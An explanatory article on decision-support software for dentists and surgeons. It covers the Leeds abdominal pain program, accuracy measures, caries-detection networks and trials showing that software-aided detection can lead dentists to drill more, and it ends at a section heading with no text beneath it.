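# Clinical decision-support systems for dentists and surgeons

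## What decision-support software does for dentists and surgeons

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or suggested actions. In dentistry, it marks possible decay on X-rays, estimates a patient's risk of new cavities and suggests treatments. In surgery, it predicts complications, checks drug orders and warns surgeons during operations. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace the idea to the 1970s. In the traditional design they describe, software matches a patient's characteristics against a stored body of clinical knowledge and presents an assessment or suggestion to the clinician, who then decides.

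The software can output a flag, a risk estimate or a recommendation. A flag is a mark or warning that something may be present or may go wrong, such as a box drawn around a dark patch on a tooth. A risk estimate is a probability, such as a 12% chance of pneumonia after an operation. A recommendation is a suggested action, such as filling the tooth or postponing the operation. A clinician who gets a flag still has to judge whether the problem is real and what to do about it, whereas a recommendation reflects a position on both already taken by the people who wrote or trained the software.

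American rules for health-record software make similar distinctions. *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme for such software, lists the type of output among the details that belong with each predictive tool. ONC treats predictions, classifications and recommendations as separate types.

### Two patients

At a check-up, a dentist takes the patient's history and examines her mouth before deciding whether she needs X-rays, as the American Dental Association and the American Academy of Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology (2026) recommend. At this stage, the dentist can also estimate how likely she is to develop new cavities, using the Cariogram, one of the most popular tools for this purpose.

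When a dentist takes bitewings, which are X-rays of the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth that show decay between them, software can flag suspected decay by outlining it on the image. *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (Mallineni, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that also gives the amount of decay as a number. Some imaging systems also propose possible diagnoses or recommend another scan, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Dentomaxillofacial Radiology Education*. When prescribing, the dentist might consult Drugs4dent, a medicines tool for dentists. *Acceptability and usability of Drugs4dent®, a dental medicines decision tool* cites an earlier pilot in which the tool, combined with teaching, was effective against inappropriate antibiotic prescribing, though it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the teaching.

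The second patient is a man with diabetes who may need part of his bowel removed. For planned operations like his, the decision is mostly made at a clinic visit two to four weeks ahead. That timing comes from interviews with 20 surgeons and anaesthesiologists at one American teaching hospital, reported in *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025). At that visit the surgeon can enter 20 facts about him into the risk calculator of the American College of Surgeons' quality programme, NSQIP, and get the probabilities of 18 bad outcomes within 30 days. The clinicians interviewed disliked the typing and tended to use the calculator only for patients they already thought high-risk, so it had little chance of catching a risk they had missed. The hospital's own prototype, MySurgeryRisk, takes its data automatically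 from the medical record and estimates the risk of nine complications.

This patient's team also receives flags, such as a warning that two drugs interact, and recommendations, such as a reminder to prescribe treatment against blood clots in the legs. Both usually appear in the software for ordering drugs and tests. *Clinical decision support systems* (Beeler, Bates and Hug, 2014) reviews evidence that the blood clot reminders are effective.

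The clinicians whom Davidson and colleagues interviewed did not want a recommendation on the largest decision, whether to operate at all. One said the idea "feels icky". Another objected that the developers had trained the model only on patients who had surgery, which seems the stronger reason. The model therefore estimates the risk of operating but not the risk of leaving the patient alone. A sound recommendation would need both estimates, and it would also need to account for what the patient wants. Some patients decline an operation once they learn how likely they are to spend weeks on a ventilator or to go to a rehabilitation facility instead of home.

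### Written rules and learned patterns

Software can produce any of these outputs in two main ways. In a rule-based system, people write medical knowledge as IF-THEN statements. For example, IF the patient takes the blood thinner warfarin AND the dentist orders the antibiotic metronidazole, THEN show a bleeding warning. Anyone can read the rule and dispute it, but someone has to update it as practice changes.

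To build a system that learns from data, developers supply many past cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Developers don't write the rule the model follows, and often nobody can state it after training, which is why Davidson's interviewees and much of the literature call such models black boxes.

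Orthodontics has both rule-based and learned systems. *AI in orthodontic treatment planning* (Baxmann, Zsoldos and Kárpáti, 2026) reviews 19 systems. One from 2002 chose a type of headgear by applying clinicians' rules to three measurements of the teeth and skull; in 95.6% of cases, at least six of eight experts found its choice acceptable. A neural network from 2016 learned from patient records whether to extract teeth before fitting braces, and agreed with the expert decision 93% of the time. In the review, learned systems were often better at telling cases apart, while the reasoning of rule-based ones was easier to follow. The difference in performance can be small. In one study of 435 profile photographs, a hand-written rule identified a type of jaw misalignment with about 74% accuracy, compared with 76% for the best simple learned model and about 70% for deep learning.

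Most of these percentages measure agreement with orthodontists. The reference standard, which is the judgement or test result used to decide whether a tool's output is correct, was usually expert opinion, and orthodontists disagree about extractions. A score of 93% on such a standard doesn't show whether patients did better.

### The Leeds abdominal pain program

An early surgical system had a firmer reference standard, because surgeons often operated and could see inside the abdomen. Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. Doctors recorded symptoms and signs on a structured form. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes a terminal in the clinical department, linked to an English Electric KDF9 computer, that displayed a probability for each diagnosis. The seven diagnoses included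 appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific abdominal pain", meaning pain with no apparent cause.

The calculation used Bayes' rule:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

The probability of a disease given a finding depends on how common the disease is and how often patients with that disease show the finding. In the Leeds trial described below, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. Multiplying gives 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098 for non-specific pain. Appendicitis, which was a little over half as likely as non-specific pain before the examination, is now twice as likely in a patient with this tenderness. The program repeated the multiplication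 for each recorded finding and each disease on the list.

The formula was fixed, but its numbers had to come from somewhere. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) compared records of 600 real cases with estimates from six clinicians, testing both on the same 472 patients. Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, recounts that the program performed significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates. Experienced doctors could diagnose the disease and still misjudge how often its symptoms occur.

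The main trial ran for eleven months in 1971 and covered 304 emergency patients. The team withheld the program's output from the treating doctors and compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final diagnosis. The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 279 patients (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), often after several more hours, when the signs could have become clearer. The team counted as failures eight patients whose conditions were not on the program's list and two whose data the doctors could not agree on.

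This was a test of the program alone. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested whether doctors did better with it, comparing results from before and after the system was introduced in eight centres, with 16,737 patients in all. The first doctor's diagnosis was right 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34).

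Much of the gain in diagnostic accuracy came from a structured paper form listing what doctors should ask and look for. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone and reached 64.8% with the form and computer, so more than half of the improvement appeared without the computer. The program's top diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of cases, a lower rate than in 1971.

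Later results were worse. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Graham Sutton (1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48–59% of them, while the clinicians were right in 65%. In a review that year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, he criticised the design of the earlier studies but accepted that patients had fared better where hospitals introduced the system. He attributed this improvement to the forms and to the feedback doctors received.

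According to Hasman, the program worked less well in other hospitals because each hospital receives a different mix of patients, which changes how common each disease is, and because doctors in different places mean different things by the same clinical term. Either difference makes the probabilities used in Bayes' rule wrong. The desktop version also took about five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 a day. Seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after a year. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, attribute this to a lack of support from consultants, the attitude of junior doctors and too little clerical help.

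### How to read an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure of 91.8% doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a tool makes. The 1971 trial includes enough detail to distinguish them for the most common dilemma, telling appendicitis from non-specific pain.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program chose appendicitis | Senior doctor chose appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Non-specific pain | 149 | 6 | 27 |

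Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags. The program flagged 84 of 85 (99%), and the doctors flagged 75 of 85 (88%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a test does not flag. If non-specific pain counts as healthy, the program's specificity was 96% (143 of 149) and the doctors' was 82% (122 of 149).

Positive predictive value is the share of marked cases that have the disease. In these two groups the program diagnosed appendicitis 90 times and was right 84 times, or 93%. Negative predictive value is the share of unmarked cases that don't have the disease. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If software with the same 99% sensitivity and 96% specificity checked 1,000 tooth surfaces, 20 of them decayed, it would mark about 20 decayed surfaces and about 39 sound ones, so only about a third of its marks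 would be right.

Many models produce a score, and someone must choose the operating threshold, the score above which the software shows a flag or places a patient in a higher risk group. Suppose five patients have surgery. The two who develop complications had scores of 30% and 12%, and the other three had scores of 20%, 10% and 5%. A threshold of 25% catches one of the two complications with no false alarms. With the same model, a threshold of 11% catches both but raises one false alarm. For the Cariogram, Mallineni and colleagues report sensitivity from 41% to 75% and specificity from 65.8% to 88%. At 41% sensitivity, the tool misses 59 of every 100 patients it should identify.

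The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The five patients above form six such pairs, and the model ranks five of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give them inaccurate probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 should have the outcome. If 20 do, the model has predicted half the actual risk. Doubling every score would correct this without changing the AUROC, because the order of the patients stays the same. Calibration is probably more important than ranking for a surgeon who quotes the number to a patient.

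Clinicians may override the software, either by acting against a recommendation or by dismissing a flag. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Poor specificity encourages both justified and mistaken overrides. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many trivial warnings begin to dismiss all of them, including important ones.

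### Why dentists and surgeons are different users

Many dentists work alone or in small practices, where the same person examines the patient, reads the X-ray, proposes the filling and drills the tooth. Dentists who are paid per procedure earn more by treating than by waiting, and this can matter even if they are not greedy. Early decay is often ambiguous on an X-ray, and if software wrongly flags decay, the dentist may fill the tooth without a second clinician looking at the image. An unnecessary filling does much less harm than most surgical errors, but drilled enamel does not grow back, and drilling removes much of the evidence of whether the tooth needed a filling.

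Surgeons may also be paid per operation, but more people are usually involved in the decision to operate. The clinicians in the study by Davidson and colleagues relied on anaesthesiologists' notes and risk scores, deferred to senior colleagues and sent high-risk patients to heart or lung specialists before going ahead. This gives several people a chance to question a wrong risk estimate. The error can also spread when one doctor writes a score in the notes and the next takes it as fact.

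Those safeguards are weaker in an emergency, when the team may still be deciding while staff prepare the patient for theatre, and during the operation itself. A surgeon cannot undo a cut to the wrong duct, so a warning that arrives a few seconds late is useless. Software used during an operation therefore has to work faster than a program for reading bitewings, since a dentist can usually look at the image again or wait some months and take another.

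## How software reads dental images and suggests treatment

Software learns to mark decay on bitewings from other bitewings on which dentists have already marked it. This labelling is slow. In *AI-Dentify*, Pérez de Frutos, Helland and colleagues (2024) trained their models on 13,887 bitewings that six experts had annotated individually. Some teams ask experts to draw a box around each lesion, while others ask them to outline it. The outline produces a mask, which is a second image of the same size in which every pixel is labelled "decay" or "not decay".

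### From bitewing to coloured overlay

A segmentation network learns from such masks and scores every pixel in a new image. Several dental programs now use a design from *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), originally built to trace cells and nerve tissue in microscope images.

A U-Net processes the image in two stages. In the first, it slides small grids of weights, three pixels by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies the nine brightness values by the nine weights and adds up the results, so one grid might give a high total at an edge between light and dark. After every two such steps it keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height. Later layers can then combine information from a wide area, for instance that a dark patch lies just below the point where two teeth touch, but the reduction discards the patch's exact position.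 The second stage enlarges the result step by step and, at each size, joins it to the more detailed version saved from the first stage, which restores the position while keeping the context.

For each pixel, the last layer produces one number per class. With two classes, a standard formula turns the numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

p(decay) = exp(a_decay) / (exp(a_decay) + exp(a_sound))

If the network's two numbers for a pixel are 1.2 for decay and 0.2 for no decay (invented values), the score for decay is 0.73. During training, the penalty for a pixel is minus the logarithm of the network's score for the expert's label. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the expert marked decay and 1.31 if the expert didn't. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total penalty over all pixels. Ronneberger and colleagues also made pixels from rare classes count more toward the total, which matters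 in dentistry because decay covers a tiny part of most bitewings. Because labels were scarce, they randomly warped their training images, and in one task they needed only 30 originals.

Developers set a cut-off to turn a map of scores into a marked area on the image. The program in *Deep learning for early dental caries detection in bitewing radiographs* counted a pixel as decay if its score was above 0.55. The developers tried every value from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and chose the one whose output agreed best with experts' diagnoses on a separate set of images. A second U-Net outlined the enamel and the dentine, the softer layer beneath it, and the program deleted any supposed decay outside both. It then displayed the remaining area on the bitewing.

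Developers often report how much the software's outline overlaps with an expert's. *Automated Dental Caries Segmentation in Panoramic Radiographs Using Dual-Stage Deep Learning* (2026) reports that, on X-rays of both jaws, the area of decay marked by both the software and the expert was 90% of the area marked by either. This overlap is high, but it only measures how closely the software matched the expert's drawing.

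Commercial products also score each finding as a whole, and a second threshold on that score determines whether the dentist sees a mark. In *Diagnosis of interproximal caries lesions in bitewing radiographs*, García-Cañas, Bonfanti-Gris and colleagues tested one product, Denti.AI, at four settings of this threshold, using 300 bitewings from 150 patients who attended a private clinic in 2019 and 2020. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

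| Marks shown | Decayed surfaces marked (of 579) | Sound surfaces marked (of 2,067) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above 0% | 504 | 697 | 87.0% | 66.3% | 42.0% |
| 25% or more | 404 | 302 | 69.8% | 85.4% | 57.2% |
| 50% or more | 330 | 130 | 57.0% | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| 75% or more | 241 | 31 | 41.6% | 98.5% | 88.6% |

García-Cañas and colleagues preferred the 25% threshold because it separated healthy from decayed teeth best overall. A dentist who tends to fill whatever the software marks would be safer with 75%. The rows also show that the score is not a reliable probability. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removes 89 correct marks and 99 wrong ones, so findings scored between those values were correct slightly less than half the time.

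### What counts as decay

All these figures were calculated by taking somebody's judgement as the truth, and dentists disagree a good deal about bitewings. In *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs* (Tichý, Kunt and colleagues, 2024), four experts marked the same 100 images, and their lesion counts ranged from 241 to 425. A program that perfectly copied the expert who marked the fewest lesions would miss well over a hundred of those marked by the expert who found the most.

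Teams usually combine several opinions, and the rule for combining them affects how many surfaces count as decayed. In *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* (Giannakopoulos, Kavadella et al., 2026), two university specialists separately read 1,540 tooth surfaces. One found decay on 192 surfaces and the other on 178. Counting only the surfaces where both found decay gives 154, while counting those where at least one did gives 216. The specialists discussed their disagreements and settled on 193.

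Histology, the examination of the cut tooth itself, shows much more reliably whether a tooth is decayed. In *Developing the Benchmark*, Boldt, Schuster and colleagues (2024) set extracted teeth in a holder that imitated a patient's bite and took X-rays from seven angles. They then sawed each decayed tooth just in front of the lesion and ground towards it in small steps, photographing as they went, until they reached its greatest extent. Thirty examiners (hospital dentists, private dentists and students) read the X-rays. They found 56.5% of the decayed surfaces and correctly identified 95.6% of the sound ones, and they were weakest on lesions confined to the enamel. They also mistook for decay 45% of the notches that the researchers had drilled into healthy teeth.

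Boldt and colleagues did not test software, but their result limits what "accurate" can mean for software tested against dentists' labels. A program that reproduced their examiners' readings exactly would score 100% against those readings and still miss more than four in ten real lesions. A trained network may do somewhat better than the dentists who labelled its training images, since a panel finds more lesions than a single dentist does and random labelling errors partly cancel out, though errors that most dentists share do not.

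Researchers can't extract teeth from healthy patients to check an X-ray, but they can use what dentists find when they open teeth for treatment. García-Cañas and colleagues did this for decay in the dentine. The treating dentist drilled into the lesion, applied a dye that stains decay, and removed the soft tissue. Drilling into enamel lesions just to confirm them would be unethical, so for those they relied on a visual examination and the X-ray. This method is better than opinion alone, but the dentist only opened teeth that already seemed decayed. A lesion that the dentist missed would count as a sound surface, and software that found it would be marked wrong.

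### The ADEPT study

The software's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps dentists read bitewings better. *The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to find out. It tested AssistDent, which puts an orange arrow on the screen wherever it finds possible decay confined to the enamel between teeth. The dentist can move or delete the arrows and add new ones.

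The researchers had 23 dentists read 24 bitewings, randomly assigning 12 of the dentists to read them with the arrows and 11 without. The images came from a teaching hospital and general practices, and the team had not used them to train the software. An expert panel identified 65 enamel lesions and 241 healthy surfaces in the images. The dentists without arrows found 44.3% of the lesions and wrongly marked 3.7% of the healthy surfaces. The dentists with arrows found 75.8% and wrongly marked 14.6%. The 71% increase in sensitivity that the paper reports is relative; the absolute increase was 31.5 percentage points.

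To see what those rates would mean in a clinic, suppose dentists examine 1,000 surfaces, 100 with enamel decay and 900 sound.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed surfaces found (of 100) | 44 | 76 |
| Decayed surfaces missed | 56 | 24 |
| Sound surfaces wrongly marked (of 900) | 33 | 131 |
| Share of marks that are right | 57% | 37% |

The software adds about 32 true findings and about 98 false ones, or roughly three false findings for each additional lesion detected. This ratio depends heavily on how common decay is. In the study's images, 21% of surfaces were decayed, and the same calculation gives 1.3 false findings per additional lesion. If 5% were decayed, the ratio would be between six and seven. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that decay was more common in their images than in the general population.

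The size of the benefit is also uncertain. At least three experts marked each image, and the team counted a lesion as real if any one of them had marked it. Some of the lesions that unaided dentists "missed" may therefore be places where most of the panel saw nothing. The software had also been trained on the panel's marks, combined under the same rule, so its arrows would push dentists towards the panel's habits, including any mistaken ones, and the scoring would count those shared mistakes as correct. Three of the four authors were directors or employees of the company that makes AssistDent. The rise from 44% to 76% is large, and these problems don't show that it was imaginary, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders.

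### Accuracy tests since 2025

Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested Diagnocat, a commercial product that colours suspected decay and prints a probability beside it. They used 100 bitewing X-rays from a university clinic in Cyprus and kept the default threshold of 50%. Diagnocat marked 141 of the 193 decayed surfaces (73.1%) and left 1,270 of the 1,347 sound ones unmarked (94.3%). About one in three of its marks (77 of 218) were wrong.

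The program's overall accuracy was 91.6%, and 96.1% of the surfaces it left unmarked were sound. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because a program that never marked anything would have scored 87.5% on each. The team excluded images in which neighbouring teeth overlapped, so results in a busy practice could well be worse.

Diagnocat did much worse at finding decay around existing fillings. The preprint *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems for Secondary Caries on Bitewings* (Chaves and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial and three experimental systems on 885 filled surfaces. Specificity was between 95.7% and 98.6%, but sensitivity was only between 32.7% and 48.7%. Chaves and colleagues call this a conservative profile that helps to avoid unnecessary treatment. Paritosh Katyal, who works for a dental voice-software company and published a review of the preprint,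 objects that the systems are simply missing disease. Of 103 lesions that reached the dentine, the commercial products found between 27 and 51, and Diagnocat found 41. Katyal's reading seems fairer, because "conservative" suggests that someone chose a high threshold on purpose, and these figures don't show that a lower one would find the missing lesions without adding too many false marks.

A test in American veterans produced more false alarms. Dentaltown's *JADA Pilot Study Tests Two FDA-Cleared AI Tools* (2026) reports that Owais Farooqi and colleagues compared two products with the adjudicated records of 90 patients, whose average age was about 61. For decay, specificity was 80% for one product and 84% for the other, and 97% of each product's negative readings were correct. The researchers concluded that the tools can rule out disease and reduce false positives. The figures support the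 first conclusion, but the second is harder to accept for decay, since one product flagged one in five healthy cases. It fits better for bone loss around the teeth, where specificity was near 94%.

Some recent results are better. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 87.0% for decay on periapical X-rays, which show a tooth down to the tip of its root. *From remote screening to precision prevention*, a July 2026 review, cites a systematic review of 20 studies in which sensitivity ranged from 44% to 86% and specificity from 85% to 98%. Differences in images, lesion types and study design explain part of this spread, so one study's figures are a poor guide to how the same product will perform in a practice.

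### From a mark to a treatment

When the software marks a lesion correctly, the dentist still has to decide whether to monitor, seal or fill it. That choice depends on how deep the lesion is, whether the surface has broken into a cavity, whether the decay is still active, and how likely the patient is to develop more. A bitewing X-ray shows the depth approximately and gives only limited evidence about the other factors.

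Published schemes can assign different treatments to decay of the same depth. *Deep Learning for Caries Detection and Classification* links each depth to a treatment. Enamel decay can regain its lost minerals, decay in the outer dentine commonly needs a filling, and decay close to the pulp (the living tissue inside the tooth) needs a protective covering over the pulp or a root canal treatment. In *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection*, Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues (2020) reserve fillings for decay deeper than the outer third of the dentine. They assign lesions within that outer third to infiltration, in which the dentist soaks a liquid resin into the porous surface to stop the decay without drilling. For those lesions, a program built on the first scheme would recommend drilling and a program built on the second would not, even if both measured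 the depth perfectly.

The two schemes differ partly because Schwendicke and colleagues assume that a lesion in the outer dentine hasn't yet broken the surface. A bitewing often can't confirm this because it compresses the whole thickness of the tooth into one flat image. The dentist has to look at the surface and probe it, which is difficult where two teeth touch.

Activity is harder still to judge, because a growing lesion and one that stopped years ago can look identical on a single image. An earlier bitewing taken at a similar angle helps. Without one, the dentist may have to wait and compare the image with a later one. Devlin and colleagues note that the number of lesions on the image helps to predict the patient's risk of future decay, and that a patient who suddenly develops many early lesions needs an investigation into medical or social causes. But the image doesn't show how often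 the patient eats sugar, brushes or uses fluoride.

Software that reads only the current bitewing X-ray might mark a shallow enamel shadow the same way in three patients who may need different care. The first is an adult with few fillings who had the same shadow four years ago, so the dentist can leave it alone and check again later. The second is a teenager with five other new lesions, who probably needs fluoride, advice about sugar and perhaps infiltration. In the third patient, the dentist separates the teeth slightly and finds a small hole, which traps plaque and may need a filling.

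The likely treatment also determines which kind of error matters more. Devlin and colleagues argue that finding more early lesions justifies extra false marks, because a dentist who follows guidelines won't fill an enamel lesion, so the patient gets nothing worse than unneeded preventive care. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* argues instead that specificity matters more than sensitivity, because treatment for decay is irreversible. Which argument holds depends on whether the dentist would respond to a false mark with preventive care or a filling.

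Schwendicke and colleagues quantified this in a simulation. Their U-Net, trained on 3,293 bitewings, found 75% of lesions on test images, while individual dentists found 36% on average. They used accuracy data for both to simulate teeth from the age of 12 over the patient's lifetime. With the software, a tooth lasted 64 years on average and cost 298 euros to look after, compared with 62 years and 322 euros without it. But when they assumed that dentists filled every lesion they detected, including early ones, the software led to higher costs and earlier tooth loss. The simulation simplifies a lot. It assumes that dentists using the software match its accuracy exactly and never override a mark, and the price of 8 euros per use is a guess. Still, it shows that better detection can harm patients if dentists respond by drilling, so the trials of dentists' treatment choices in the next section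 matter more than another accuracy figure.

### Tools that go beyond detection

Some software recommends treatment directly. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 2026 system from October University for Modern Sciences and Arts in Egypt for teeth that have had root canal treatment. Such a tooth may have too little left above the gum to hold a crown. The dentist can expose more of it by reshaping the gum and sometimes the bone, or can fix a post inside the root to support the rebuilt tooth. The system takes measurements from ordinary two-dimensional X-rays and advises on both procedures.

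The system was more than 99% accurate at locating a post and at judging whether enough tooth remained. But two measures of overlap between its outline of the tooth and the experts' outlines were only 0.52 and 0.66. A poor outline should make any judgement based on measuring the tooth less accurate, so the 99% figure needs confirmation on other images. One of the developers told Asharq Al-Awsat that the next step is to test the system on more varied images and compare its recommendations with those of specialists.

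Other tools try to predict what will happen during a procedure. When a dentist removes deep decay, the drill may break through into the pulp, and a warning beforehand could change the plan. The reference standard is unusually good because the dentist can see whether the pulp is exposed. But the outcome also depends on technique, since a dentist who deliberately leaves some softened dentine over the pulp will expose it less often. The predictions of a model trained on patients from one group of dentists therefore partly reflect how those dentists drill.

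When removing lower wisdom teeth, the main worry is injury to the nerve that supplies feeling to the lower lip and chin, which runs through a canal in the jawbone close to the roots. On a flat X-ray, the root and canal may appear to overlap even when they are some distance apart. Cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, shows their positions more clearly, and a segmentation network can outline both and measure the gap. A small gap does not necessarily mean the nerve will be injured. To predict lasting numbness, developers would need records of which patients lost feeling after surgery, and they would need a great many patients because few do.

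Implant planning software can outline the bone, the nerve canal and the neighbouring roots, then propose a size and position for the implant that keeps it a safe distance from the canal and roots. A match between the software's plan and an expert's doesn't show whether the implant will last, which also depends on things outside the scan, such as smoking and gum disease.

Researchers have also begun to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as general advisers. *AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support in Dentistry* (Meer, Alqarni and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on diagnosis in oral medicine and gum disease. Among other measures, it reported each model's distance from a perfect score as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. This is useful for ranking models, but it gives a harmless slip and a missed cancer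 the same weight if both lower the score by the same amount. Written test cases also leave out a hard part of the job, because someone has already examined the mouth, noticed the white patch on the tongue and decided to mention it. In practice, a dentist who overlooks the patch will not type it into the chatbot.

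## What dentists decide when software marks a lesion

In most studies of dental software, researchers only count the lesions found and missed. In a few trials, they also recorded what dentists would do about each one. The dentists and students in all the trials below worked from stored images and case records, so they couldn't probe a tooth, ask about diet or find out whether a patient would rather wait.

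### The Berlin trial

Between October 2020 and January 2021, Sarah Mertens and colleagues at the Charité university hospital in Berlin recruited 22 dentists from the hospital and from private practices. Each dentist read 20 bitewings from a pool of 140. Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* that the dentist drew a slip of paper from an envelope before each image to determine whether the software would be available. Every dentist read ten images with the software and ten without, so a dentist who drills unusually readily could not bias the comparison.

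All the dentists looked at the plain X-ray first. If the slip allowed it, they could then switch on coloured overlays from a commercial program, dentalXrai Pro, which showed decay in red and fillings and crowns in blue. They told an assistant which lesions they saw and how they would treat each one. They could choose no treatment or a treatment that was non-invasive (such as fluoride varnish), micro-invasive (such as resin infiltration) or invasive (such as a filling). The reference standard was the decay that five experts had marked beforehand.

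The dentists found 81% of the lesions with the software and 72% without it, and they did not wrongly mark significantly more sound surfaces when using it. The improvement came from enamel lesions. The software made no significant difference to the detection of decay in the dentine, which is easier to see.

The software changed which treatments dentists chose. DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* reports that the share of enamel lesions for which dentists chose invasive treatment rose from 17% to 24%. For lesions in the outer third of the dentine, it rose from 55% to 66%. Non-invasive treatment of enamel lesions also rose, from 32% to 36%, so some of the newly found decay did get the gentler care that supporters of early detection want.

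The extra invasive treatment of enamel is hard to defend, because decay there can still be reversed. Treatment schemes disagree about the outer dentine, so some of the additional fillings there may have been right.

### How better detection leads to more drilling

A dentist who fills a fixed share of the lesions she finds will fill more teeth if she finds more lesions. As a hypothetical example, suppose she fills one in three enamel lesions she finds, and software helps her find 70 of every 100 instead of 50. She would then place about 23 fillings instead of about 17. Something close to this happened with enamel lesions in Berlin.

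This explanation doesn't work for lesions in the dentine, because the dentists found about as many of those with the software as without it. They seem to have become more willing to fill lesions they would have noticed anyway. Perhaps a red patch makes a doubtful shadow look like definite disease, or perhaps the dentist treats the mark as a colleague's agreement and stops hesitating. The trial can't separate these possibilities.

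Mertens and colleagues warned that a more sensitive tool could increase both false positives and overtreatment, according to Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries*. Their results support the warning about overtreatment better than the one about false positives, which did not rise significantly. Most of the worrying decisions concerned decay that the experts agreed was there, so improving the software's specificity would not have prevented them.

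One proposed remedy is for the software to recommend a treatment for each lesion based on its depth, instead of only marking the lesion. This might stop some dentists from drilling into enamel, but depth alone is not enough information for recommending a treatment.

Falk Schwendicke, who headed the Charité department that ran the trial, co-founded the company that sells dentalXrai Pro. This conflict of interest calls for some caution about the gain in sensitivity, but it gives little reason to doubt the finding about invasive treatment, which is unfavorable to the company.

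### Where the dentists looked

The Berlin team also put an eye tracker under the monitor and recorded where each dentist looked. After discarding poor recordings, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues kept 170 readings without the software and 179 with it.

With the software, the dentists' gaze settled more often on teeth with fillings or crowns (a median of 68 times per image, compared with 47) and less often on teeth with neither decay nor restorations (25 compared with 32). They also noticed decay in the outer enamel sooner, after about 7 seconds instead of 17. The difference in timing is based on 11 readings with the software and 8 without, and could be due to chance.

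Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues call this viewing "more efficient", which seems too strong. Of the 27 comparisons they list between the two conditions, four were statistically significant. The clearest effect was that dentists gave extra attention to restorations, which they had not been asked to find. One explanation the researchers offer is that the blue patches over restorations were large and stood out against the grey image.

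They also found that dentists reading bitewings tend to go from each tooth to its neighbour, but with the software they did this a little less and jumped to the opposite jaw more often. The change was small, but a dentist who relies on overlays to direct the search might be slower to notice decay that the software has left unmarked.

The recordings also help explain the extra fillings. Dentists generally switched the overlay on in the second half of their viewing time, after looking for themselves. By then, many had probably formed an opinion about the larger lesions, which fits the idea that the red patches made them more willing to act on what they had already seen.

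### What the extra fillings cost

Patients keep filled teeth for decades, too long for a trial of a few months to follow. In *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection*, Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022) instead used a simulation, applying the accuracy and treatment choices from the Berlin trial to back teeth in imaginary patients who start at age 31. In this kind of simulation, called a Markov model, a tooth is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as filled or lost, and at each step it has a set probability of moving to another. A filling may hold, or it may fail and need more treatment, and after enough failures the patient loses the tooth.

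With or without the software, the teeth lasted an average of 49 years, at an average cost of 330 euros. The software was the better value in 41% of the simulation runs and unaided reading in 43%, so the model provides no basis for preferring either.

The 2020 simulation by Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues had favoured the software, but its main result assumed a sensible treatment for each depth of decay. The two simulations differ in other ways, including the patients' starting age, but the 2022 analysis attributes the lack of benefit to invasive treatment by the dentists in the trial, who found more decay early and then drilled it.

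### Fewer false alarms in Munich

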